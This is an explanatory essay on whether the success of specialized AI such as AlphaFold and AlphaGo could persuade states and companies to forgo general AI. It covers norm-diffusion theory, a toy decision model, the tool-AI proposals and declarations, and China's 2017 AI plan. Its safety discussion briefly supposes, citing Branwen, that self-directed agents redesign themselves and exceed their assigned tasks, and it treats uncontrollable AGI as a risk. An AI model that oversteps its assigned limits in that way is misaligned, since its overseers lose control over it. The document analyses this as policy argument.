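# Using the success of specialized AI to persuade rivals against general AI

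## What the strategy is and what it would have to change

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do one thing, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein, and several of these do it better than any person. Others, such as the models behind ChatGPT, attempt almost any task a user can put into words. The largest AI companies want to extend these broad systems until they match or exceed people at nearly all mental work, a goal usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general AI.

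Opponents of general AI fear that people would lose control of it, or that it would give a few firms or states too much power. They want governments and companies to stop developing it, or at least to wait, but a country or company that stops alone has no assurance that the others will stop too. One proposed answer is to persuade the others by example. If specialized systems can deliver new medicines, better forecasts and stronger industry, a government or company can get most of what it wants from AI without general AI, and may lose interest in building it.

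In this strategy, a rival is any state or company whose pursuit of general AI the persuader wants to stop, including one in the persuader's own country. For an American campaigner, OpenAI is as much a rival as the Chinese government. A demonstration is a public success of a specialized system that someone presents, or others interpret, as evidence of what such systems can do. The definition includes others' interpretations because many of the best-known successes came from laboratories that don't want to talk anyone out of general AI. Google DeepMind, for example, is pursuing it.

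### The terms

A specialized AI system, also called narrow AI, performs one task or one family of tasks. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre adds that such a system needs retraining before it can do anything else and that its scope is predictable. For example, a top chess program may find moves that no human foresees, but it will only play chess. A standard example of specialized AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence.

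The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, sorts AI systems by performance, measured as the share of people they outperform, and by the range of tasks they cover. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the framework's table, which places AlphaFold at the highest level of performance but at the narrow end of the range. AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go, is likewise superhuman at Go and, according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), "not competent at anything else". The strategy is to persuade a rival to settle for systems like these, which perform very well on a narrow range of tasks.

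The border between specialized and general AI is blurry. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, count a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. By that measure, a model with trillions of parameters is still specialized if it only offers users content recommendations. But they concede that the count depends on what one calls a task. A language model that translates messages on a social network could be doing "social media", "translation" or merely "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text), and the label affects how general it looks. This is a practical problem for anyone who hopes rivals will promise to build only specialized systems, because the two sides would first have to agree on how broadly to define a task.

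General AI, or AGI, means AI able to do most or all cognitive tasks at human level or above. That is close to the definition by the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg which the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) adopts in *The Hopium Wars*, but several others are in use:

- OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, has "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
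- Aguirre wants a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sets the bar for "full" AGI at top expert level in essentially everything, which no single human reaches.
- Leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test, the ability to generate $100 billion in profits. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that on a test of this kind BlackRock's Aladdin, which they call a trading algorithm, would be more general than a language model.

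Researchers also have no settled way to measure progress toward AGI, a gap that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) aims to fill. The only examples available are forerunners. In March 2025, Aguirre listed no existing system as full AGI and gave GPT-4 and Claude as examples of general-purpose AI, which handles many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. Superintelligence is further off. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system more cognitively capable than large organizations of humans.

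How a rival defines AGI determines what a demonstration of specialized AI has to match. A company that sees AGI as a source of revenue could in principle be content with specialized products that sell well. A government that thinks of AGI as a machine able to replace whole ministries of experts will not find even an excellent protein predictor equivalent.

The strategy's main advocates prefer the term "tool AI". Tegmark defines it as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals", and gives autonomous driving as an example. This category is wider than specialized AI. Aguirre's version combines narrow systems with general-purpose ones of roughly human ability, provided that people keep guaranteed control, and it includes advanced coding assistants. So the evidence does not quite match the proposal. AlphaFold shows what one kind of tool AI can do, but a coding assistant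 may impress a rival because it is fairly general.

The people who run the strategy are norm entrepreneurs, political scientists' term for people who try to establish a new norm, meaning a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. The classic case is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, which required armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. AI researchers have made smaller efforts of this kind. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) cites an open letter in which researchers condemned GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan, and complained that their field lacked norms for responsible release.

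### How norms spread, and where a demonstration could act

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives the standard account of how such efforts succeed or fail. It divides a norm's development into the stages of emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people and motives drive each stage, so a demonstration would serve a different purpose in each.

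During emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states. They do this largely through framing, or choosing words that make an audience see an issue differently. Campaigners against female genital mutilation made little progress while they called the practice circumcision, and much more once they called it mutilation and violence against women. Entrepreneurs also have to address their audience's interests. Dunant's movement had to convince military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. A demonstration of specialized AI's success could help with both framing and interests. It could present AI as a way to find cures rather than replace people, and support the argument that a state can give up general AI and still become rich, healthy and strong.

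A norm can take a very long time to emerge. Finnemore and Sikkink date the campaign for women's suffrage from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848. It took until 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, but some forty-eight more followed within the next twenty years. They suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states have accepted them, and stress that many never reach one. The temperance movement, for example, failed even though it shared many organizers with the campaigns for suffrage and against slavery.

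In the cascade, which is the fast stage, states adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because they want to gain legitimacy, conform, or be well regarded. Finnemore and Sikkink use the phrase "demonstration effect" for this stage, but the early adopters are demonstrating the norm itself. The paper also reports the hypothesis that norms spread more readily when they are held by states that others see as successful models. To be a model in that sense, a country would have to renounce general AI and then visibly prosper on specialized systems. A breakthrough from a country or laboratory that is also building general AI is not an example of restraint. It may even encourage others to imitate the wrong thing, since some scholars whom Finnemore and Sikkink cite think that developing states may buy high-tech weapons more for status than for use.

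Internalization comes when people stop debating the norm and just follow it. Much of this happens through professions, which train doctors, soldiers or economists to value certain things above others and reinforce those values through repetition. At this stage a demonstration would act slowly, through daily use. Biologists and engineers who get what they need from specialized systems year after year could come to regard them as the proper form of AI, and bring that view to the ministries and companies that employ them. This is conjecture, and it assumes that the earlier stages have gone well.

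Finnemore and Sikkink's account of tipping should worry the strategy's supporters, because it depends on which states adopt a norm as well as how many. Some states are "critical", meaning that the norm's aim is compromised without them. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 could well have helped it to spread. The United States refused, but the norm cascaded anyway, and each country that gave up mines still reduced the harm that mines do. With general AI, the critical states and companies are the few able to build it, and a single holdout among them could undo the restraint of all the rest. Governments with no prospect of building general AI could easily promise not to build it, but their promises would have little effect.

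Finnemore and Sikkink also acknowledge that rational choice models can explain how new information changes what someone does, but not how their underlying preferences change. They found no good theoretical treatment of persuasion. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still described norm entrepreneurship in AI as an agenda for research. A demonstration primarily gives a rival information, and separate evidence is needed to show whether it also changes what the rival wants.

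### What a demonstration might do to a rival

A rival that sees a specialized system succeed publicly may copy, buy or download it. The rival may also come to want general AI less. Or it may still want general AI but find a joint ban easier to accept, because specialized systems would now provide more of the benefits it would give up.

The success of specialized AI serves the strategy only if it makes rivals want general AI less or leaves them with less to lose from a ban on it. Rivals may also copy the specialized system, which is the easiest of the three effects to observe and therefore the easiest to mistake for success. But a rival can run the specialized system and still train general models. Copying could even help the general program if the two share engineers, chips and data centers.

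A ban that requires governments to give up less deserves more attention than it tends to get, because no one has to stop alone. A government that thinks stopping first would be reckless may still sign an agreement that also binds its competitors, provided it doesn't have to give up too much. A specialized system could plausibly reduce what it would have to give up.

### A small decision model

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see how these effects interact. The model is an illustration that does not come from any of the works named here, and its numbers are in arbitrary units and do not measure anything real.

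Let T be the total value a rival expects from AI if it builds general AI along with everything else, and N the value it expects from specialized systems alone. The extra value of generality is then E = T − N. Let P be the positional value of general AI, which is what the rival expects to gain by being ahead of others or to avoid losing by not falling behind. Let R be the loss the rival itself expects from general AI, such as from accidents or loss of control.

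A rival that continues expects T + P − R. A rival that stops still has its specialized systems and expects N. It therefore continues as long as T + P − R is greater than N, which is the same as

E + P > R.

All of these quantities are the rival's own expectations. A persuader who is right about the danger gains nothing until the rival believes it.

The literature contains a claim about each term. Tegmark holds that AGI for now adds little beyond what tool AI will deliver, which amounts to a small E. He also calls a race to AGI a "suicide race" in which both sides lose, which amounts to a very large R. Aguirre names fear of a rival's decisive strategic advantage, which is P, among the forces that drive states to compete. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for specialization but grant that an organization or a country may be right to seek generality for itself if it wants autonomy and resilience.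 A list of specialized successes would do little to reduce that part of E.

| Situation | T | N | E | P | E + P | R | The rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 45 | continues |
| Demonstration raises N | 100 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 45 | continues |
| Same demonstration, rival with a lower P | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 45 | stops |
| Same demonstration, restraint is mutual | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 45 | stops |
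| Mutual restraint, no demonstration | 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 45 | continues |
| Demonstration raises both T and N | 200 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 130 | 45 | continues |

At the starting point, the rival has strong reason to continue. A spectacular demonstration then doubles the value it sees in specialized systems, from 40 to 80, but the rival still continues because 50 is more than 45. The demonstration reduced E, but fear of falling behind kept the total above 45. If that fear had been somewhat weaker, with a P of 20, the same demonstration would have persuaded the rival to stop.

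If the others stop as well, there is less to fall behind in. Some P remains because someone might cheat, but at 10 it is low enough that the rival stops with room to spare. In the next row of the table, the same mutual restraint without a demonstration gives a sum of 70, and the rival refuses. That row is the reason to take demonstrations seriously. In this example, the rival stops only when there is both an agreement and a demonstration.

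The rival stops once the specialized systems are good enough for N to exceed T + P − R. That threshold is 85 out of 100 when P is 30, and 65 when P is 10. If P is larger than R, no demonstration can be enough, because the rival would still have a reason to continue even if specialized systems delivered every benefit of general AI (N = T, so E = 0). Someone who believes that the first to build general AI will dominate everyone else, and who thinks the risks are modest, is in that position. The persuader would have to change the rival's mind about the race or the danger, which a better protein predictor would not do.

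In the last row, the demonstration backfires because the rival takes it as evidence about AI as a whole. N rises from 40 to 100, a larger gain than in any other row, and the share of AI's value that specialized systems can supply rises from 40% to 50%. But E also climbs, from 60 to 100, because the rival's hopes for general AI have risen by more than N. A campaigner who looked only at the share would mistake this for progress. A demonstration lowers E only if it raises N by more than it raises T.

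Examples of people interpreting specialized successes in the way that raises T are easy to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists Deep Blue's win at chess, the Go programs and AlphaFold as proof that machines can outdo people at several tasks, then describes a clear trend toward flexible, generalist systems. The company was already committed to AGI, so the passage cannot show that AlphaFold made anyone want AGI more. But it does show that someone can get from "this system is superhuman at one thing" to "broader systems are coming" without a contrived argument.

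The model treats a government or company as a single decision-maker with one set of numbers. It allows only stopping or continuing, though a rival might also slow down or shift part of its budget. It also treats the terms as independent, though an impressive demonstration by a competitor could well raise P by making the rival feel behind. A working norm against general AI would add to R, because a rival would expect disapproval if it went ahead. These complications don't change the basic point that a demonstration acts mainly on N, while the decision also depends on T, P and R.

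### Three questions for every case

Anyone assessing a demonstration first needs to establish which task the system performed, how far it outperformed people or older methods, and whether it was in fact specialized. A success that depended on a general model is weak evidence for doing without one.

The next question is who adopted it. Licenses, downloads, domestic copies and purchases can show this fairly well, but evidence of adoption establishes only copying.

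Budgets and training runs are the best evidence of whether anyone wanted general AI less, since statements are easy to make. Statements can still be useful evidence, because, as Finnemore and Sikkink point out, norms leave a record of justifications. When the United States explained why it had to keep land mines in South Korea, it revealed that it recognized the emerging norm against them, because otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Similar evidence here would be a government or company that cited the strength of specialized systems as its reason for cutting back work on general AI or accepting a joint limit, or that at least felt obliged to explain why specialized systems were not enough for it.

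## The tool AI proposals of 2024 to 2026

Between October 2024 and March 2026, opponents of general AI argued for controllable tools in two long essays, two scenarios and two public declarations. Much of this work came from people connected to the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that published both declarations. Tegmark and Aguirre helped found the institute, and Aguirre contributed to the scenarios. The proposals share many assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that they are right.

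### Safety standards out of self-interest

Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* against a strategy that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the "entente". In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would get ahead on powerful AI, deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment, and share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. The adversaries would eventually find it better to join than to compete. Tegmark objects that if the United States races to AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. In his view, people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whichever country built it first would be unable to control it.

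He wants each government to act for its own reasons first and to cooperate later:

1. Each country sets safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Harmless tools face few rules or none, and dangerous ones face strict rules.
2. AGI fails the standards because nobody knows how to control it, so nobody may release it. Tegmark extends the rule to development, as regulators do with bioengineering that could cause a pandemic.
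3. National regulators compare notes and harmonize their rules, partly because companies want approval to export.
4. The United States and China together press other countries to adopt the standards, so that AI companies can't escape them by moving to a state with a weak or corrupt government.

The standards would be numerical. Tegmark notes that a jet engine's failure rate has to stay below 0.0001% per hour, and a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown below 0.0001% per year. A company that could prove a similarly low risk for AGI would be free to sell it, and he expects the prospect of profit to attract funding for research on controlling AGI. A rival could therefore accept his plan and still hope to own an AGI one day, as long as it agreed that nobody can control one yet.

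In the decision model, this argument is mostly about R, the loss that a rival itself expects from general AI. Tegmark thinks that neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party gains by letting a domestic company build a machine that would take power away from it, so each should stop even without a treaty. At the model's starting point, the extra value of generality (E) and the positional value (P) add up to 90, and R is 45. A government that accepted Tegmark's view of the danger would put R well above 90 and stop at once, even if it had seen no impressive tools. The benefits of tools matter more for governments that are half convinced, because they could decide to stop if they had less to give up.

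Tegmark supports his other claim, that E is small for now, by listing uses for tools, including medicine, self-driving cars, energy, education and weapons that commanders can control. The list shows that tools are useful, but E depends on how much AGI would add to them, which he doesn't estimate.

Someone could accept the whole list and still want to race to AGI. A reader commenting on *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. People who mainly fear a Chinese-led dictatorship may see AGI as a defense against it. Tegmark answers that an AGI nobody controls cannot defend anyone, and that both powers could keep deterring each other with increasingly strong tools. He acknowledges that supporters of the entente take loss of control seriously but predict that they will avoid it. Whether the leading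 country could control its AGI is a technical question that AlphaFold's success does not help answer.

Tegmark's comparison with medicines and aircraft also has a weakness. Governments regulated those products after they had killed people. In 1938, the United States began to require proof of a drug's safety before sale because a liquid medicine had killed about a hundred people the year before. Tegmark needs governments to act on a danger they know only from argument, while companies promise them large benefits.

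### Most of the benefits now, the rest later

Aguirre discusses the benefits at greater length. In the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep the Future Human*, he sorts AI systems by whether they are autonomous, general and highly capable. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying, and those with two both more useful and more dangerous. He would forbid systems with all three.

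| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | yes | no | no |
| Small language model | no | yes | no |
| AlphaGo | no | no | yes |
| Passive "oracle" that answers questions on many subjects | no | yes | yes |
| Full AGI | yes | yes | yes |

Aguirre also says that a tool must remain under human control. People must make the important decisions, and where a system acts alone, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do. The guarantee must include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes that developers will one day prove some properties mathematically, such as that a person can always switch the system off, but he admits that such proofs now work only for quite short programs and simple properties.

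Aguirre argues mainly that tools can deliver "(almost) everything" people want from AI. Some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognize speech or model scientific data, are already narrow. Science also has people to do the general thinking, so physics needs better instruments for its physicists rather than an artificial physicist. Aguirre acknowledges a serious exception, which is that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and he calls this "a real cost".

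He replies that waiting is still the better choice. If general AI has an enormous benefit that tools can't supply, people can get it later, once they know how to build such a system safely, but they can't undo a loss of control caused by rushing. A rival therefore gives up less by waiting, because E is only delayed.

How much that helps depends on the rival's patience. Suppose a rival that waits gets the extra benefits of general AI safely after twenty years, and that E is 60 and R is 45, the decision model's starting values. A government that discounts the future at 3% a year values those later benefits at about 33 today, so it loses about 27 by waiting. If the others also wait and P falls to 10, the total is 37, which is below R, and the government waits too. If P is 30, the total is 57, and it continues. A company whose investors expect 10% a year values the same benefits at only about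 9, so it loses about 51 by waiting, which exceeds R even without P.

In this example, a credible promise of general AI later persuades a patient government to wait as effectively as a spectacular tool does now, but it does little to persuade an impatient company. Patients who will die in the next twenty years may side with the company, since Aguirre says only that "almost everyone" will still benefit.

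He also addresses P by describing an AGI race between the United States and China as a contest over which country superintelligence gets first, so that being ahead has zero or negative value. He offers governments that want security an "Apollo project" in place of a "Manhattan project". It would fund security features built into AI chips, methods of proving what software can do, the rewriting of vulnerable software, and a national program of AI in science. Better defenses would be worth having whatever rivals did. But they would reduce P only for a government that thinks they would hold against an opponent with AGI, and a government that expects AGI to be decisive has little reason to think so.

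### A world that chose tools

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025) presents two scenarios of what might result, both running to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them for the institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, after interviewing researchers and technologists. In one, the world has developed controllable tools, often narrow ones, instead of pursuing AI with much generality or autonomy. The other is about "d/acc", a program of decentralized and defensive technology.

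The question behind the tool scenario is "What happens if we choose to scale tools, not agents?" That "we" would have to include every company and government able to build general AI. Petrini and Erkers can describe a way for all of them to agree, but even a convincing description would show only that such cooperation is conceivable. The Foresight Institute offers the scenarios as starting points for critique and says they are not predictions.

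The interviews come closer to evidence, because nearly every expert preferred a future with tool AI, at least for the near term. Contributors to that scenario included people at Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the kind of rivals the strategy has to persuade. But they took part as individuals, and the Foresight Institute warns against treating the scenarios as their official positions. Aguirre was also a contributor.

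The finding was also limited to "the near term". When the institute announced the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter was surprised by the finding, because a ban on AI agents had received one vote out of 39 in a survey he had run there. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution that kept the option of AGI open, and that they might have answered differently if asked about using only tools forever. The experts were apparently willing to postpone general AI, but their answers don't show that they had lost interest in it.

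Metaculus, a forecasting platform, hosts questions about milestones in both scenarios and accepts forecasts until 2030. A $5,000 prize for the best comments on these questions encouraged contributors to write good arguments rather than make accurate forecasts.

### Would rivals settle for tools?

The best-known argument against tool AI predates these proposals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents, meaning systems that act for themselves, would outcompete tools that only supply information and leave people to approve and carry out every action. He gives two reasons. Agents are better at acting because they don't have to wait for a person, which gives their owners an economic advantage. They also become better at thinking, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, when to consult outside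 software and how to improve their own design.

If Branwen is right, a rival that settles for tool AI gets worse predictions and slower decisions. N, the value of specialized systems alone, is then smaller than it looks, and P is higher because anyone who cheats by using agents will pull ahead.

But the argument is about autonomy, which differs from generality. A program that plays Go or bids in auctions can act without human approval and still do only one thing. Aguirre allows his tools some autonomy as long as its limits are guaranteed, so he can accept much of Branwen's first point. The second is harder for him to accept. An agent that finds its own data, uses other programs and redesigns itself will tend to go beyond the task its developers gave it, and a guarantee that prevents this also removes part of the agent's advantage.

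Another reply, based on Tegmark's standards, is that regulation can keep a more competitive product off the market. An airline, for example, can't buy an uncertified aircraft, however fast it flies. This works within a country whose government enforces the rule, but it works between countries only if the other governments have adopted the rule too, and persuading them to do so was the original problem.

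A second objection, common on internet forums about AI, is that general AI could earn companies far more than specialized tools. AlphaFold does one job, whereas a general digital worker could take on any job that a person does at a computer. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, and workers receive roughly half of it. A company that captured 1% of that pay would earn about $500 billion a year. No list of scientific tools offers a company nearly that much revenue, and OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", describes the larger market.

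Aguirre's remark that physics already has physicists is only a partial answer, because tools make existing experts more productive but don't remove the shortage of them. Physicists are few and take decades to train. A developer could run as many copies of a digital physicist as its computers allowed, day and night, for the price of electricity.

The value of AGI to a company differs from its value to a country, because the company collects the savings when software replaces staff, while the government has to deal with the unemployed. *Keep the Future Human* holds that fewer jobs would disappear outright without AGI, though Aguirre still expects huge displacement over a period of years. A government that fears mass unemployment may therefore assign E a lower value than its own companies do, or count the lost jobs as part of R. The same tool could satisfy a ministry but not a company, which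 is a reason to assess the responses of rival governments and companies separately.

Critics also complain that "tool AI" covers far more than systems like AlphaFold. When a reader questioned whether tools are safer than other AI, Tegmark replied that he had defined them as controllable, and that a system without a quantitative guarantee would fail his standards. The reader objected that most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition would include independent agents as long as someone could control them. Under that definition, a proposal to build tool AI is little more than a proposal to build AI safely.

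A guarantee of control addresses safety, but defining tool AI so broadly also weakens the argument about its benefits. The proposals credit tool AI with the benefits of very broad systems, including Aguirre's composite systems, which combine limited parts into something "both highly general and highly capable". AlphaFold's success proves little about what such systems can deliver.

Another reader pointed out that the broad tools are also dangerous, because a perfectly obedient assistant could help its user build an AI that nobody controls. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. Each such restriction lowers N, so the tools that would most satisfy a rival are also the ones regulators would have most reason to limit.

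### The Statement on Superintelligence and its successor

By late 2025 the campaign had moved from publishing essays to collecting signatures. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on October 22 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

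The Statement is narrower than the strategy because it covers superintelligence but not AGI. A company could comply while building a machine that matches people at every mental task. The accompanying text mentions tools in one sentence, as a possible source of "unprecedented health and prosperity". Most of the text is about the dangers, from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction, all of which belong to R in the decision model.

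The signatories came from several countries and opposing political camps. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the first signatories included five Nobel laureates and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who work in Canada, also signed, as did the British businessman Richard Branson. The American signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute also lists seven former members of Congress, as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

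The Chinese signatories are the most relevant to persuading rivals. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* identifies Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who directs a Tsinghua institute for AI research. Scientists of this standing can spread an idea within their profession and perhaps to a government ministry. However, neither their signatures nor those of employees at American laboratories committed an institution to anything, and most of the prominent politicians on the list had left office.

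A broader text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), followed in March 2026. According to the declaration, its drafters met in New Orleans from January 26 to 28. It repeats the call for a prohibition but puts much more weight on the alternative, "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". It also demands off-switches, liability for developers and protection for children. It has the support of 908 named individuals and 313 organizations.

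One of those individuals is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division. His signature links the declaration more closely to a leading developer than most of the others do, but he signed as an individual, which does not commit Microsoft. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American federation of trade unions, supported the spirit of the text and added demands on bargaining rights and jobs. Some members of the coalition evidently care more about whether people keep their work than about how intelligent AI becomes.

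The campaign also published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters. In it, 80% preferred to keep humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated AI. The poll also found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. As the campaign reports it, the choice between oversight and speed does not mention falling behind China, so we can infer little from the result about how voters would weigh P.

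Signatures and polls measure support, but they can't establish that a government or developer changed course. Some company leaders called for slower progress after the petition, but the timing alone doesn't show that the petition influenced them, and a slowdown is a weaker step than a prohibition.

Newer proposals rely more openly on agreements and enforcement. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre presents a series of essays that still favors purpose-built tools but adds legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a plan from July that goes further. It recommends a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, under which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead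 of a single year. A rival could still aim to build superintelligence under such a deal and would only have to accept inspections and a later date.

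## AlphaGo and China's turn to AI, 2016 to 2017

The tool AI proposals depend on rivals wanting general AI less once they see what specialized systems can do. The most famous government reaction to a specialized system seems to be evidence against this. In 2016 and 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat two of the world's best Go players. In July 2017, the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many writers have since called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race.

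### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround the other's stones. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 80. The number of possible games therefore has about 360 digits in Go and 124 in chess, and no computer can check them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that avoids checking every game by using neural networks, programs trained on examples, to judge which moves deserve attention and who is winning.

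The first of these, the policy network, estimates which moves a strong player would choose. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then learned from games against earlier versions of itself, a method called self-play, and came to beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

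The value network estimates who will win from a given position. An early version memorized its training games, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone. DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each.

During a match, a tree search uses both networks to explore possible continuations. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

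Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average result in the search so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries promising moves early, but a move's bonus u shrinks with every visit, so the search tries other moves too. At the end of each line, the search averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. AlphaGo then plays the move the search has visited most. The search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger one from self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

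AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Before then, no program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board, and experts had thought this was at least a decade away. But AlphaGo was a specialized system, with no use outside Go.

### The two matches

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee puts the Chinese audience at more than 280 million and says that most Americans barely noticed the match.

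The second match took place in China in May 2017, against the world's top player, 19-year-old Ke Jie. AlphaGo won 3–0. Ke had written beforehand that "the future belongs to AI", Quartz reported that July. During one game, he took off his glasses to wipe away tears. Kai-Fu Lee describes an outpouring of public sympathy for him.

Far fewer people in China could watch this time. According to the researcher Gabriele de Seta, the authorities banned websites and platforms from covering the match live, even in text. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, suggests that the government feared a blow to national pride in a game China had invented.

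### Who called it a Sputnik moment

The phrase "Sputnik moment" spread in July 2017, after two professors who had advised on the government's AI plan spoke to the New York Times. Ding reports them as saying that AlphaGo was a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Quartz's account of the same interviews is milder, and says AlphaGo's victories played a role in the plan's ambitions. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) also took the phrase from the Times, so these reports all rest on the same testimony. The professors were in a position to know, but they were anonymous, and advisers who want money for their field have a reason to make the situation sound urgent.

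Kai-Fu Lee made the phrase famous. He runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, which gives him an interest in the story, though he concedes that the excitement "didn't quite rival" America's reaction to Sputnik. Much of his evidence concerns investors, founders and students. For example, Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, overtaking Americans for the first time. He also notes that the Chinese government issued its AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo.

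That timing is a reason to doubt that the Ke Jie match had much influence. The government finished the plan on July 8, and a national strategy that involves many ministries takes longer than a few weeks to draft. If AlphaGo influenced the plan, it probably did so through the match against Lee Sedol, sixteen months earlier.

The better evidence dates from 2016. Ding reports that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, hit their high for the year right after Lee Sedol's defeat. In April, thinkers from the Chinese armed forces attended a workshop on what the match meant for military command. Some months later, the joint operations center of the Central Military Commission, which commands those forces, argued in a publication that AlphaGo had "demonstrated the enormous potential of artificial intelligence in combat command" (quoted in CNAS's *Understanding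 China's AI Strategy*, 2019). Parts of the Chinese state thus took a result in Go as evidence about military command, which mattered much more to them.

### What the government announced

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives three sets of goals:

| By | Position of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
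|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | in step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | world-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | the world's primary AI innovation center | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

Ding cites an estimate of about 15 billion yuan for the core industry's output in 2017, so meeting the first target required tenfold growth in three years.

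Most of the uses in the plan are practical, such as manufacturing, medicine, farming, city management, courts and defense. The plan also calls for basic research into areas such as brain-inspired and autonomous intelligence. Whether it sets a goal of building AGI depends partly on how one translates a Chinese term that some translators render as "general-purpose" AI. The plan is therefore good evidence that the government wanted more AI of nearly every kind, but weaker evidence that it wanted a machine able to do all human mental work.

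### Causes other than Go

China had begun planning for AI before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In 2015 the State Council started "Internet Plus", a campaign to spread internet technology through the economy. A three-year plan for AI followed in May 2016, only two months after the match. The plan's opening presents it as a way to carry out the 2015 policy, according to CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The armed forces had started to invest more in AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014, according to Ding. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had also spent heavily on AI well before the government set targets.

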